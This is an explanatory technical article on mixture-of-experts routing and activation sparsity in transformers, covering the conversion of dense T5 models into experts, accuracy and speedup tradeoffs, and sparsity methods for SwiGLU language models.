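# What routing patterns in sparsified networks reveal about how the networks use their parameters

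## What are experts and routers, and what does a routing pattern record?

A mixture of experts (MoE) is a neural-network layer that contains several small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. A small component called the router scores the experts for each input and selects which ones run. The idea dates from the early 1990s. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) brought it to large language models, using layers with up to thousands of experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes it as the dominant way of scaling such models today.

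The router makes a discrete choice for every input, so anyone who can run the model can record its choices. This record, the routing pattern, is easy to collect, and researchers have read it as evidence of what each expert does. The strength of that evidence depends on what happens inside the layer and on how the experts were formed.

### Tokens, hidden states and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text; the feed-forward network (FFN) then processes every token separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it to what is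 already there, and the running sum that results goes by the name of the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, write it out (leaving aside some rescaling steps) as

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (attention update of layer j + FFN update of layer j), for j = 1 to ℓ

where h₀ is the token's vector before the first layer. The additive form matters for everything that follows, because it makes the contribution of any one component a definite vector that a researcher can measure or take away.

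The feed-forward network computes its update with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and two bias vectors, b₁ and b₂:

F(x) = σ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the hidden state x into a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron. T5-Large, a language model with 700 million parameters, has 4,096 neurons in each such layer. The function σ then acts on each number separately, and W₂ turns the list back into a vector the size of the hidden state. For each neuron, a column of W₁ determines which hidden states activate it, and a row of W₂ is the vector it adds to the output, in proportion to its activation.

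When σ is the activation function ReLU, it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron at zero is inactive. It multiplies its row of W₂ by zero, so skipping it does not change the output. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, illustrate this with a network of four neurons, two of which are positive for a certain input, so half of each matrix is enough to compute the same F(x). In a layer with activation sparsity, only a small share of neurons is active on a typical input, and most of the arithmetic is unnecessary. Many newer models instead use SwiGLU, which multiplies two transformed copies of the input and almost never yields an exact zero, so skipping a weakly active neuron in those models only approximates the output.

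### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer puts N experts, E₁ to E_N, where the single feed-forward network used to be. Each expert is itself a feed-forward network with its own weights. In the form that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out, the router multiplies the hidden state by one learned matrix to get a score for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

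s = xW_r

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores (top-k routing), runs only those, and adds up their outputs according to the weights:

y = Σ p_i E_i(x), over the k selected experts

In an example with invented numbers, a layer of four experts with k = 2 receives the hidden state x = (1, 2). The router holds one vector for each expert: (2, −1), (0, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying each vector by x, entry by entry, and adding the products gives the scores 0, 2, −1 and 1. The softmax converts these to 0.087, 0.644, 0.032 and 0.237. Experts 2 and 4 have the two highest scores, so only they run.

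Suppose expert 2 has two ReLU neurons and no biases, and receives the input (1, 2). The first neuron has incoming weights (1, 0.5), so its value is 1 + 1 = 2. The second has incoming weights (1, −1), which give 1 − 2 = −1, and ReLU sets this to zero. If the active neuron's row of W₂ is (1, 0), expert 2 outputs (2, 0). If expert 4 outputs (−1, 3), the layer's output is 0.644 × (2, 0) + 0.237 × (−1, 3), or about (1.05, 0.71). Adding this to the residual stream changes it from (1, 2) to about (2.05, 2.71).

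In this calculation the two weights add up to 0.88 because the softmax also gave weight to experts that did not run. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, note that many recent models therefore rescale the selected weights to sum to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of about (1.19, 0.81). Shazeer and colleagues also got weights that sum to one, by discarding all but the top k scores before taking the softmax. Both methods select the same experts as the calculation without rescaling but give them different weights, so anyone comparing router weights between models has to know which convention each model follows.

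The record for this token at this layer is the pair {2, 4}, perhaps with the two weights. Routing repeats for every token in every MoE layer, so the full routing pattern of a text is a large table. The entries for one token, read from the first layer to the last, form its expert path. The same word can take different paths in different sentences because the router's input is the hidden state, which attention has already mixed with the context.

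That table does not include the outputs (2, 0) and (−1, 3). If expert 4 had returned (0, 0), the entry would still be {2, 4}. Herbst and colleagues point out that in real models, too, selection gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, but the expert may still write a vector close to zero into the residual stream.

### Why only part of the model runs

The design is attractive because it separates a model's total parameters, which are all those it stores, from its active parameters, which are those it uses to process one token. In a dense model the two are equal, because every parameter runs on every token. In the example above, half of the expert parameters are active. Real models run a smaller share. By Herbst and colleagues' count, Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts on each token and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6%, while OLMoE-1B-7B has about one billion active parameters out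 of seven billion. The fraction of experts that run is usually lower than the fraction of all parameters that run, because attention and some other parts of the model run on every token.

Fedus and colleagues built their models on the hypothesis that adding parameters helps even when the computation per token stays fixed. Shazeer and colleagues had found support for this in 2017, in models that predate the transformer. They kept the computation at about eight million multiply-and-add operations per token, with four experts running each time, and raised the number of available experts from four to 4,096. The largest model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 24% lower than that of comparable models without the extra experts.

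Using fewer experts per token does not reduce memory in the same way, because any expert may be needed for the next token. ElKady and colleagues worked with a model that had 35 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. It took up 70.5 gigabytes before compression, regardless of how few experts each token used.

### Keeping the experts in use

Without intervention, a router tends to keep selecting the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself, because experts selected early receive more training, improve faster, and so receive still more tokens. Gale, Narayanan and colleagues (2022), in *MegaBlocks*, a system for training such models on graphics processors, describe the worst case, in which some experts get no tokens and so stop learning. Imbalance also wastes hardware capacity, because the usual software computes all experts in parallel and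 needs equal batches.

The common remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training adds to the model's ordinary prediction error. In the version of Fedus and colleagues, where each token goes to a single expert, it is

loss = α · N · Σ f_i · P_i

with f_i the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, P_i the average weight that the router gave expert i, and α a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. With four experts and perfectly even traffic, every f_i and P_i is 1/4 and the penalty equals α. If the router sends everything to one expert with full confidence, it rises to 4α. Some newer models balance the traffic by other means, such as adjusting the router's scores directly.

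Developers partly impose even usage across experts, so it is weak evidence that the experts matter equally. The pressure to balance usage can also send a token to an expert that suits it less well. Some systems also cap the number of tokens an expert may take in one batch. A token above the cap skips the expert, and the residual stream carries its hidden state forward without that expert's update. A log of the router's choices therefore includes selections where the chosen expert never processed the token.

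### Converted models and trained mixtures of experts

Networks that run in parts come from two quite different histories, and the routing pattern means something different in each.

A converted model starts as an ordinary dense model. After training is over, researchers sort the neurons of each feed-forward network into groups, for example by how often they are active together, and treat each group as an expert. Zhang and colleagues did this with T5. Regrouping neurons changes nothing in the mathematics, and if all the groups run, their outputs add up to exactly the original F(x). The router comes last, and its job is to forecast which groups will contain the most activation for a given input. The layer then adds up the selected outputs without weights. (With the invented numbers above, and no bias, that would give (2, 0) + (−1, 3) = (1, 3).)

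In a trained MoE, by contrast, the experts and router learn together from the start, and nobody assigns topics or tasks to experts beforehand. An expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it, and the router learns from how well the selected experts did.

So a converted model's routing pattern reflects, more or less accurately, structure that the dense network had before the router was added, and the original network is still available for comparison. In a trained MoE, the routing helped create any structure the model has. A strong link between an expert and a kind of input may then result from an early accident that training reinforced, and there is no unsplit original to check against.

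### Terms for what a unit represents

Interpretability research, which studies what the internal parts of a network do, has its own terms for the difficulties that arise with routing patterns.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and attention heads can be polysemantic, and take this as a reason to doubt that a network's architectural parts are its natural functional parts. An expert can be polysemantic too, in which case any single label for it is wrong or incomplete.

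Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features (directions in the space of hidden states that correspond to concepts) than the space has dimensions. The directions overlap slightly, and the network relies on few features being present at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

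A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to undo the overlap. It learns to rebuild a model's activations h from a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, by minimising ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Here D is the decoder, and λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the inputs that activate it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property, such as whether a token is a verb, from a hidden state or from neuron activations. If it succeeds, the information is present and easy to read out, but the model may not use it. A router with linear scores has much the same form as a probe, but it is trained without human labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what its choices mean.

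Ablation means removing a component or setting its output to zero, then comparing the model's behaviour before and after. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists it among the interventions that can test whether an internal variable is necessary or causally relevant for a behaviour on a specified range of inputs. Sharkey and colleagues caution that such interventions can put the model in a state that did not occur in training, and this unfamiliar state may itself cause some of the damage.

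### Four claims that a routing pattern may support

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between explaining what activates a component and explaining what it does afterwards, and they criticize the field for often treating hypotheses about components as conclusions. We can use this distinction to separate four claims about an expert, each stronger than the last. Suppose an expert seems to be related to closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

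1. **The router selects the expert more often for some inputs than for others.** Counting is enough to establish this. The expert might run on 30% of the tokens in LaTeX documents and 6% of the tokens elsewhere.

2. **A stated property of the input predicts the selection.** LaTeX documents differ from other texts in many ways at once, so the counts leave open whether the brackets, the backslashes or the mathematics drew the router. The property has to predict the selection on new text, and do so better than its rivals, for instance on brackets in program code.

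3. **The expert performs a stated function.** This concerns the output, which the routing pattern does not contain. The update that the expert writes into the residual stream should push the model towards producing a closing bracket where one is due.

4. **The model depends on the expert for that function.** An expert may do exactly what its label states while other components do the same job. Ablation has to make the model worse at closing brackets, and by more than the removal of a comparable expert would, with its other abilities largely intact.

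## How is a finished network split into experts, and what does that cost in accuracy?

The method that Zhang and colleagues call MoEfication began with a count. They took T5-Large, whose 48 transformer layers form an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes the answer. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on one task) on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that the model sorts into positive and negative, and counted the neurons with a positive value in each feed-forward network. On 90% of inputs, fewer than 5% of the neurons were active. (The 2021 preprint gives 80% of inputs, the version of 2022 gives 90%.)

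However, every neuron was active on some input, so there were no permanently idle neurons to delete. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar method, pruning, which permanently removes the smallest weights, and accuracy on SST-2 dropped markedly. Any saving has to come from choosing which neurons to use for each input.

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues presented this as a way to reduce computation. For publication, they changed the subtitle to *Transformer Feed-forward Layers are Mixtures of Experts* and added the larger aim of verifying whether "functional partitions" emerge in these layers as they do in the human brain. The accuracy results support the first aim much more directly than the second.

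### How few neurons are active

The finding holds across models and tasks. The table gives the average percentage of neurons active per input in four sizes of T5, on pre-training text and after fine-tuning on SST-2, MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension).

| Model | Pre-training text | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 4.18 | 5.53 | 5.59 | 4.94 |
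| T5-Base | 2.85 | 2.24 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| T5-Large | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 1.98 |
| T5-XLarge | 1.52 | 2.46 | 2.45 | 1.79 |

Fine-tuning raised the percentage in ten of the twelve cases. Zhang and colleagues guess that several neurons start to learn the same task-specific pattern, though they did not test this.

Li, You and colleagues (2022) at Google independently confirmed the sparsity in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* by training a T5-Base model and tracking the percentage of neurons that were active. About half were active at the start, as expected from random weights. By the end the average was 2.7%, with 12.0% in the densest layer and 1.1% in the sparsest. In the first encoder layer of a trained T5-Base, about 93.5% of the neurons were active less than 10% of the time but none was permanently inactive, so the low average did not come from a few neurons always firing while many never did.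 Wider models had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher number of them, so a larger model still needs more computation per token even if it skips every zero.

### Grouping the neurons

Skipping the zeros is hard because they appear only after the layer has multiplied the hidden state by W₁, which is half of its arithmetic. As Li and colleagues point out, sparsity gives an immediate saving only in the second matrix. Saving on both requires predicting which neurons will be active before the layer computes them. Predicting each of 4,096 neurons separately would take about as much computation as the multiplication itself, which is one reason to work with groups of neurons.

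Zhang and colleagues split each feed-forward network of T5-Large into 128 experts of 32 neurons each. They kept the experts the same size so that hardware can process them in parallel. A good split puts neurons that are often active together into the same expert, so that a few experts cover most of the activity on any one input. The team tried two ways of finding such a split.

Neurons with similar columns in W₁ should respond to similar inputs, so the researchers grouped the columns using balanced k-means, a clustering algorithm that produces groups of equal size. This method needs only the weights, not any data.

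**Partitioning a co-activation graph.** Here the researchers ran the training examples through the model and recorded which neurons were active together. Each neuron is a node in a graph, and the strength of the link between neurons n and m is

co-activation(n, m) = Σ h_n(x) · h_m(x), over all inputs x for which both values are positive

where h_n(x) is the value of neuron n on input x. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three neurons have the values (2, 0, 3), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 1) on three inputs. The first and second neurons get a link of 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The first and third are both positive only on the last input, which gives 3 × 1 = 3, and the second and third get 2 × 1 = 2. A partition into groups should keep the first two neurons together.

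Real graphs have thousands of nodes. Zhang and colleagues dropped every link weaker than the 80th percentile before partitioning. The algorithm merges strongly linked neurons into larger nodes, cuts the reduced graph in two, and swaps nodes between the halves as long as this lowers the number of links crossing the cut. Seven rounds of halving give 128 parts. The algorithm then restores the original neurons and makes further swaps. The source code for *MoEfication* includes a last step that evens out the sizes of the parts.

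Few links crossed between groups in the encoder, and fewer than one in a thousand did in the decoder. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the graphs are well suited to partitioning. Comparing these results with those for a graph with shuffled links would make them more informative, especially since Zhang and colleagues had already removed the weak links.

Neither method changes a single weight. Grouping only reorders the neurons, and one can write the reordering as a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column. Then

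σ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ = σ(xW₁ + b₁)PPᵀW₂ = σ(xW₁P + b₁P)PᵀW₂

The first equality holds because PPᵀ is the identity matrix. The second holds because σ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after it gives the same result. The right-hand side is the same network with its neurons in a new order, and cutting it into 128 consecutive blocks gives the experts. Adding b₂ at the end completes the original output F(x). An error arises only when the layer skips a block that contains active neurons.

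### Choosing which groups to run

At a budget of 20%, about 26 of T5-Large's 128 experts run on each token. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them, each of which scores every expert and picks those with the highest scores.

Ground-truth selection computes the whole feed-forward network first, counts the positive neurons in each expert and picks the experts with the most. This saves no computation, but it shows how well the converted model would do with a router that made no mistakes.

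Similarity selection averages the W₁ columns of an expert's neurons and computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of their angle) between this average and the hidden state. It requires no training.

The trained router is a small two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP) that takes the hidden state and predicts how many neurons in each expert will have positive activations. Zhang and colleagues trained one for every feed-forward network, on nearly five million hidden states, using the true counts as the target. Training each router took several minutes on a single GPU. In T5-Large, where a hidden state has 1,024 entries, the router uses about 147,000 multiplications per token and the full feed-forward network about 8.4 million, so routing adds less than 2% to the full network's multiplications.

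On SST-2, the trained routers matched the ground-truth selection with an accuracy of about 0.8 in the encoder and 0.7 in the decoder. The routers' errors cause most of the network's loss in accuracy.

### What the conversion costs

The next table gives T5-Large's results on ten tasks, with 20% of the neurons running and the neurons grouped using the co-activation graph. The last column shows the effect of calibration, a short round of fine-tuning after conversion. Calibration adjusts only W₂ and b₂, because the routers were trained on the activations that W₁ and b₁ produce and would no longer match the network if W₁ or b₁ changed.

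| Task | Original | Trained router | Ground-truth selection | Trained router, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 89.5 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 94.4 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 91.7 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| RTE (entailment, small data set) | 87.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
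| MRPC (paraphrase) | 88.0 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| CoLA (grammaticality, correlation) | 59.4 | 55.5 | 58.8 | 59.4 |
| STS-B (similarity, correlation) | 91.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| RACE (reading, multiple choice) | 81.3 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 79.9 |
| SQuAD (reading, finding a passage; F1 score) | 93.2 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| Average | 87.2 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 86.9 |

The conversion lowers the average score by 1.5 points. With ground-truth selection the loss is only 0.3 points, so about 1.2 points come from the router's mistakes and the rest from the budget itself. Calibration brings the average up to the same 86.9, but the recovery is uneven. CoLA, which had lost the most, recovers completely, while the two reading tasks stay 1.4 and 0.9 points below the original. The calibrated model also had some training that the original did not, so the comparison slightly favors it. Its gains over the original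 on RTE and MRPC are probably noise, since both data sets are small.

Across the models and tasks they tried, Zhang and colleagues kept over 95% of the original performance with 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters. That threshold allows a larger drop than the table may suggest. T5-Large scores 81.3 on RACE, and 95% of that is 77.2, a loss of about four points.

T5 suits the method because it uses ReLU. BERT, an earlier Google model that reads text but doesn't generate it, uses GELU, a smoother function that gives small negative values where ReLU gives zero. Zhang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in BERT-Large, continued its pre-training to let the weights adapt, and then fine-tuned and converted the result. According to the notes in the source code for *MoEfication*, around 200 training steps were enough for good performance. The swap seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. When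 Li and colleagues made the same change in a vision transformer, an image classifier, its accuracy went from 47.78% to 47.58%. But the routing pattern then describes the ReLU version, which is not quite the model researchers set out to study.

An alternative is to train a model with experts from the start. Zhang and colleagues trained two models with T5-Small's design on a collection of Wikipedia articles, one dense and one MoE with 64 experts per layer, of which 32 ran on each token. The dense model reached a prediction loss of 2.88 and the trained MoE 3.09 (lower is better). Converting the dense model raised its loss to 3.02, still below the trained MoE's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that converting a dense model can be the better choice. But the comparison holds model size constant and not training computation, since the MoE ran only half of its experts on each token. Results at this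 scale are also very weak evidence about the large trained MoEs in use today.

### Does good accuracy show that the network has functional parts?

A control run by Zhang and colleagues gives reason to doubt that experts correspond to real divisions within a network just because the network works nearly as well with a fifth of them. They also cut the feed-forward networks into arbitrary groups, taking the neurons in the order the model stores them, and ran the same routers. Each cell below gives accuracy on SST-2, MNLI and RACE, in that order. The original model scores 96.2, 89.5 and 81.3, and guessing would give about 50, 33 and 25.

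| Groups | Ground-truth selection | Trained router | Similarity to the group's average | Similarity to one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.9 / 87.3 / 80.0 | 94.1 / 84.1 / 75.0 | 90.3 / 75.9 / 56.7 | 65.9 / 36.3 / 29.2 |
| Weight clusters | 95.5 / 88.8 / 80.9 | 95.9 / 87.5 / 78.7 | 86.7 / 66.3 / 63.6 | 70.6 / 36.4 / 41.8 |
| Co-activation | 96.3 / 89.1 / 80.8 | 95.4 / 87.5 / 79.0 | 92.2 / 81.4 / 71.0 | 85.3 / 68.5 / 54.7 |

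When neurons are split into random groups of 32 and ground-truth selection picks a fifth of the groups, accuracy stays within 0.3 points of the original network's on SST-2, 2.2 on MNLI and 1.3 on RACE. A small set of groups can therefore nearly preserve accuracy even when the groups aren't functional parts of the network.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. T5-Large has about 2.5% of its neurons active on SST-2, or 102 out of 4,096. If these fell into 128 groups at random, the average group would hold 0.8 of them. By the Poisson distribution, which describes how often such chance events pile up, about 45% of the groups would hold none, 36% would hold one, and 19% would hold two or more. The 26 fullest groups would contain about 58 of the 102 active neurons. Picking 26 groups blindly would catch about 21. So knowledge of the activations takes the layer from a fifth of the active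 neurons to well over half, without any structure in the groups, and for SST-2 this is apparently enough. (Real layers differ in how sparse they are, so the true figures will vary around these.)

Good accuracy under ground-truth selection is therefore mainly a result of sparsity, and a network can become sparse without learning anything worth partitioning. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on images with random labels and on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of neurons in each layer were active. When they supplied an endless stream of random images with random labels, which the model could not memorise, roughly 10% to 20% of neurons in the middle layers were active, still far below the 50% at which training starts. They suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity. For a simplified network with random output weights, they prove that the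 first training step, on average, pushes every positive activation down, whatever the labels are.

How neurons are grouped matters once the router has to predict which groups to select. Under ground-truth selection, co-activation groups beat random ones by 0.4, 1.8 and 0.8 points on the three tasks. The advantage grows to 1.3, 3.4 and 4.0 points with the trained router, and to 1.9, 5.5 and 14.3 when groups are selected by similarity to their average. A cruder router depends more on grouping neurons that behave alike, because one prediction then holds for the whole group.

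The last column of the table, which Zhang and colleagues included as a baseline, is probably the best evidence in the preprint that the groups are in some sense real. Here the router uses the incoming weights of only one of the 32 neurons in each group. With random groups, accuracy on MNLI and RACE is close to chance, as expected, since one neuron carries no information about 31 unrelated ones. With co-activation groups, it reaches 68.5 and 54.7, so the weights of one neuron must carry a good deal of information about when the others in its group are active.

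This supports the claim that T5's neurons fall into groups that respond to similar inputs, and that a simple function of the hidden state can predict which groups will activate. The scores in the table don't measure whether the neurons in a group also have related effects on the output. The evidence for grouping is also uneven. When the router uses similarity to the average, weight clusters do worse than random groups on two of the three tasks, although one would expect that router to work best with neurons that have similar incoming weights.

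How neurons are grouped can matter much more under other procedures. *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) reports an ablation in which accuracy after fine-tuning was 58.6% with randomly drawn experts and 75.4% with clustering. Choosing neurons by their variance added another 2.3 points, and routing by similarity to past inputs added 2.4. This comparison does not contradict the T5 result, because it did not use ground-truth selection, which could have made up for a poor grouping.

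### The limit on the saving

Running 20% of the neurons does not make a model five times as fast, because conversion leaves the attention part of each layer as it was. Let f be the share of the original computation that takes place in feed-forward networks, and r the fraction of their neurons that still run. If the original computation is 1, the converted model needs 1 − f for everything else and f·r for the experts, so

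speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f·r)

leaving aside the small cost of the router. Zhang and colleagues report speedups of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.4 in floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications) at 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the neurons. Any one of these determines f. A speedup of 2.0 at r = 0.25 means that 1 − 0.75f = 0.5, hence f = 2/3. The other two values follow:

- at r = 0.5, 1 / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1.5
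- at r = 0.125, 1 / (1/3 + 1/12) = 2.4

As r, the fraction of feed-forward computation kept, approaches zero, the speedup approaches 1 / (1/3) = 3. No router or grouping can exceed this limit while the method converts only the feed-forward networks. The 20% budget in the accuracy tables cuts feed-forward computation by 80% and total computation by 53%, for a speedup of about 2.1. A 10% budget would raise the speedup only to 2.5.

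The value of two thirds also follows from the usual proportions of a transformer layer. If hidden states have d entries and the feed-forward network has 4d neurons, its two matrices take 8d² multiplications per token. The four d × d matrices that prepare attention's inputs and outputs take another 4d², so the feed-forward network accounts for two thirds of these 12d² multiplications. Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, similarly say that these attention matrices often account for over 30% of a transformer's computation, so they convert them too in some of their models.

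The maximum reduction in computation is smaller for long texts, because attention also compares each token with the others, and this work grows with the length of the text. With d = 1,024 and a text of 2,048 tokens, the comparisons add roughly another 4d² per token. The feed-forward share then falls to one half, so conversion could reduce computation by at most a factor of 2.

With 25% of its neurons in use, Zhang and colleagues' converted model needed half as many operations as the original but ran only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.

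Part of the reason is probably that a GPU processes many tokens together and different tokens need different experts. If 20 tokens each selected a quarter of the experts independently, any given expert would have a more than 99% chance of being selected at least once. The GPU then has to fetch nearly all the weights from memory anyway, and gather the tokens for each expert separately. Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they kept only the k most active neurons in each layer. This saved around 10% of the time when a T5 model with 11 billion parameters generated one text at a time on a Google TPU chip. They attribute the modest saving to a lack of hardware support for sparsity that changes with the input.

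Better software can close some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues later added an example to their code that runs the experts through FastMoE, a library for MoE layers. Szatkowski and colleagues wrote GPU code that ran a single converted layer almost three times as fast as the original. They timed that layer in isolation, on random noise, so the measurement excludes the attention computation, which limits how much a whole model can speed up.

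## Does the saving hold in current language models, and do harder inputs need more computation?

The conversion of T5 relied on exact zeros, which most current language models hardly ever produce. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as typical models that use SwiGLU, the most common gated design. Known methods can still skip neurons in such models, but they either need billions of tokens of further training or skip much less than MoEfication did.

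### Why the original method does not carry over

A SwiGLU feed-forward network has three weight matrices instead of two:

F(x) = (SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each neuron's value is the product of a gate value and an "up" value. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that turns −2 into −0.24 instead of 0. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) write the common activation functions as one family, z · sigmoid(βz). SiLU has β = 1, GELU is close to β = 1.7, and ReLU is the limit as β grows. They found that 97% of neuron values were zero in OPT 6.7B, an older model with ReLU, compared with 0% in Llama 7B.

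MoEfication's router predicts how many neurons in a group will be positive, but that count is not very informative when negative values also contribute to the output. It is also harder to tell early which neurons matter when each neuron's value is the product of a gate value and an up value. For example, using invented numbers, a neuron with a gate value of 0.1 and an up value of 20 has a product of 2, while one with values of 1 and 0.5 has a product of 0.5. A router that uses only the gate values would keep the second neuron, even though the first has the larger product. Computing both factors for every neuron takes two thirds of the layer's multiplications, so skipping neurons after that can save at most the remaining third.

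### Bringing the zeros back

The earliest responses, from 2023, used ReLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues, at Apple, replaced SiLU with ReLU in Llama 7B and trained the model on another 30 billion tokens. In a second version, trained on 50 billion tokens, they also inserted ReLUs before the attention and feed-forward matrices, so that the inputs to these contained zeros too. Computation per token fell from 6.6 billion operations to 4.8 billion in the first version and 2.9 billion in the second. Average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 68.4% to 67.1% and 66.4%, respectively. (The nine scores they list for the original model average 69.9%, so either one of the scores is a misprint or the loss is larger.) After the switch to ReLU, 62% of neuron values were zero in Llama and 94% in Falcon 7B, so the same change reduces computation by quite different amounts in different models.

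Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, one with each activation function. The results were nearly the same, and the researchers conclude that developers gained little by replacing ReLU. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, say that developers replaced it because it performed worse. A test at 1.3 billion parameters can't show who is right about models a hundred times larger.

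*Deja Vu* (2023) left the model unchanged and added small predictors that run ahead of the main computation and estimate which neurons later layers will need. This made generation more than twice as fast as with FasterTransformer, a leading implementation at the time, without a loss in quality. However, the method benefited from extreme sparsity. Liu and colleagues point out that if only 5% of the neurons are active, a predictor can select 20% to be safe and still skip most of the computation. SwiGLU models are not sparse enough to allow this margin.

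### Skipping small values without retraining

Liu and colleagues' own method, TEAL, treats small values as if they were zero. They run ordinary text through the model and record the values that enter each weight matrix. For a target share p, they choose the threshold t so that

P(|x| ≤ t) = p

and from then on the model sets every entry below t to zero and does not load the weights that belong to it. Most values lie close to zero, so a low threshold removes many of them. A transformer layer has seven such matrices, and some tolerate this better than others. The search therefore starts with no sparsity and repeatedly raises it in whichever matrix adds the least error to the layer's output. For Llama-3-8B this takes less than one GPU-hour.

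Perplexity on Llama-3-8B rises from 5.87 to 6.21 when TEAL skips 40% of the weights, to 6.67 at 50% and to 9.06 at 65%. Across the models timed, generation was up to 1.53 times as fast at 40% and up to 1.8 times as fast at 50%. These gains are for small batches, where the time is spent moving weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic.

An earlier training-free method, CATS, applies the threshold to the gate value. At 40% sparsity across the whole model, its perplexity on the same model is about 76,000, so the model no longer works. However, the comparison puts CATS at a disadvantage because it can skip only the up and down matrices. According to Liu and colleagues, 50% sparsity in these matrices amounts to roughly 25% of the whole model, so CATS has to skip about 80% of the weights in these matrices to reach 40%.

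TEAL is much less useful as evidence about neurons. At the gate and up matrices, it drops entries of the hidden state, which all neurons share. A log of its choices there would show which entries were small for a token, but not which neurons were needed to process it. Entries correspond to individual neurons only at the down matrix.

How much sparsity a model tolerates depends on its size and on which values are zeroed. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured this for the Gemma3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families. They kept just enough of the largest values in a vector to make up a set fraction of its total absolute size, and zeroed the rest. Their "critical sparsity" is the highest share of zeros at which a model retains at least 99% of its accuracy. It tended to rise with model size and was generally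 highest for the finished neuron values, though a model needs a good predictor to exploit that sparsity fully. In most of the models, it was no higher for gate values than for plain inputs.

Szatkowski and colleagues put the practical speedup from activation sparsity at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times. TEAL's speedup of 1.8 times comes at a setting where the perplexity of Llama-3-8B is 14% higher. They cite speedups of up to four times, with no loss in quality, from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. Sparsity may also save less in models that reason at length before answering. When Szatkowski and colleagues increased the sparsity of a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, its outputs tended to get longer, which would offset part of the saving per token.

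The same measurements cover a trained MoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Activation sparsity inside its experts was at least comparable to that of dense models, and some experts were far sparser than others in the same layer. This model's routing pattern shows only roughly which parameters a token uses, because many neurons in a selected expert contribute very little.

### Training the gate to choose

The strongest recent result comes from *SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026), a Meta paper that uses the gate already in every SwiGLU layer as the router. The layer computes all gate values, selects the k neurons with the largest values, and does the remaining computation only for those neurons. The model then trains under this restriction on about 30 billion tokens of web text. A neuron that isn't selected for a token gets no update from that token but can still be selected for the next one.

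The dense LLaMA-3.1-8B model averages 67.7% on eight common-sense tasks. It averages 66.0% with 25% of its neurons running and 65.0% with 15%. TEAL, applied without training, averages 56.3% and 43.0% at the same levels in Yin and Li's implementation.

The layer still runs the gate matrix in full, so the share of weights it saves is smaller than the share of neurons it skips. With a quarter of the neurons, the layer uses (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 1/2 of its weights. With 15% of the neurons it uses 43%, and it uses at least a third for any k.

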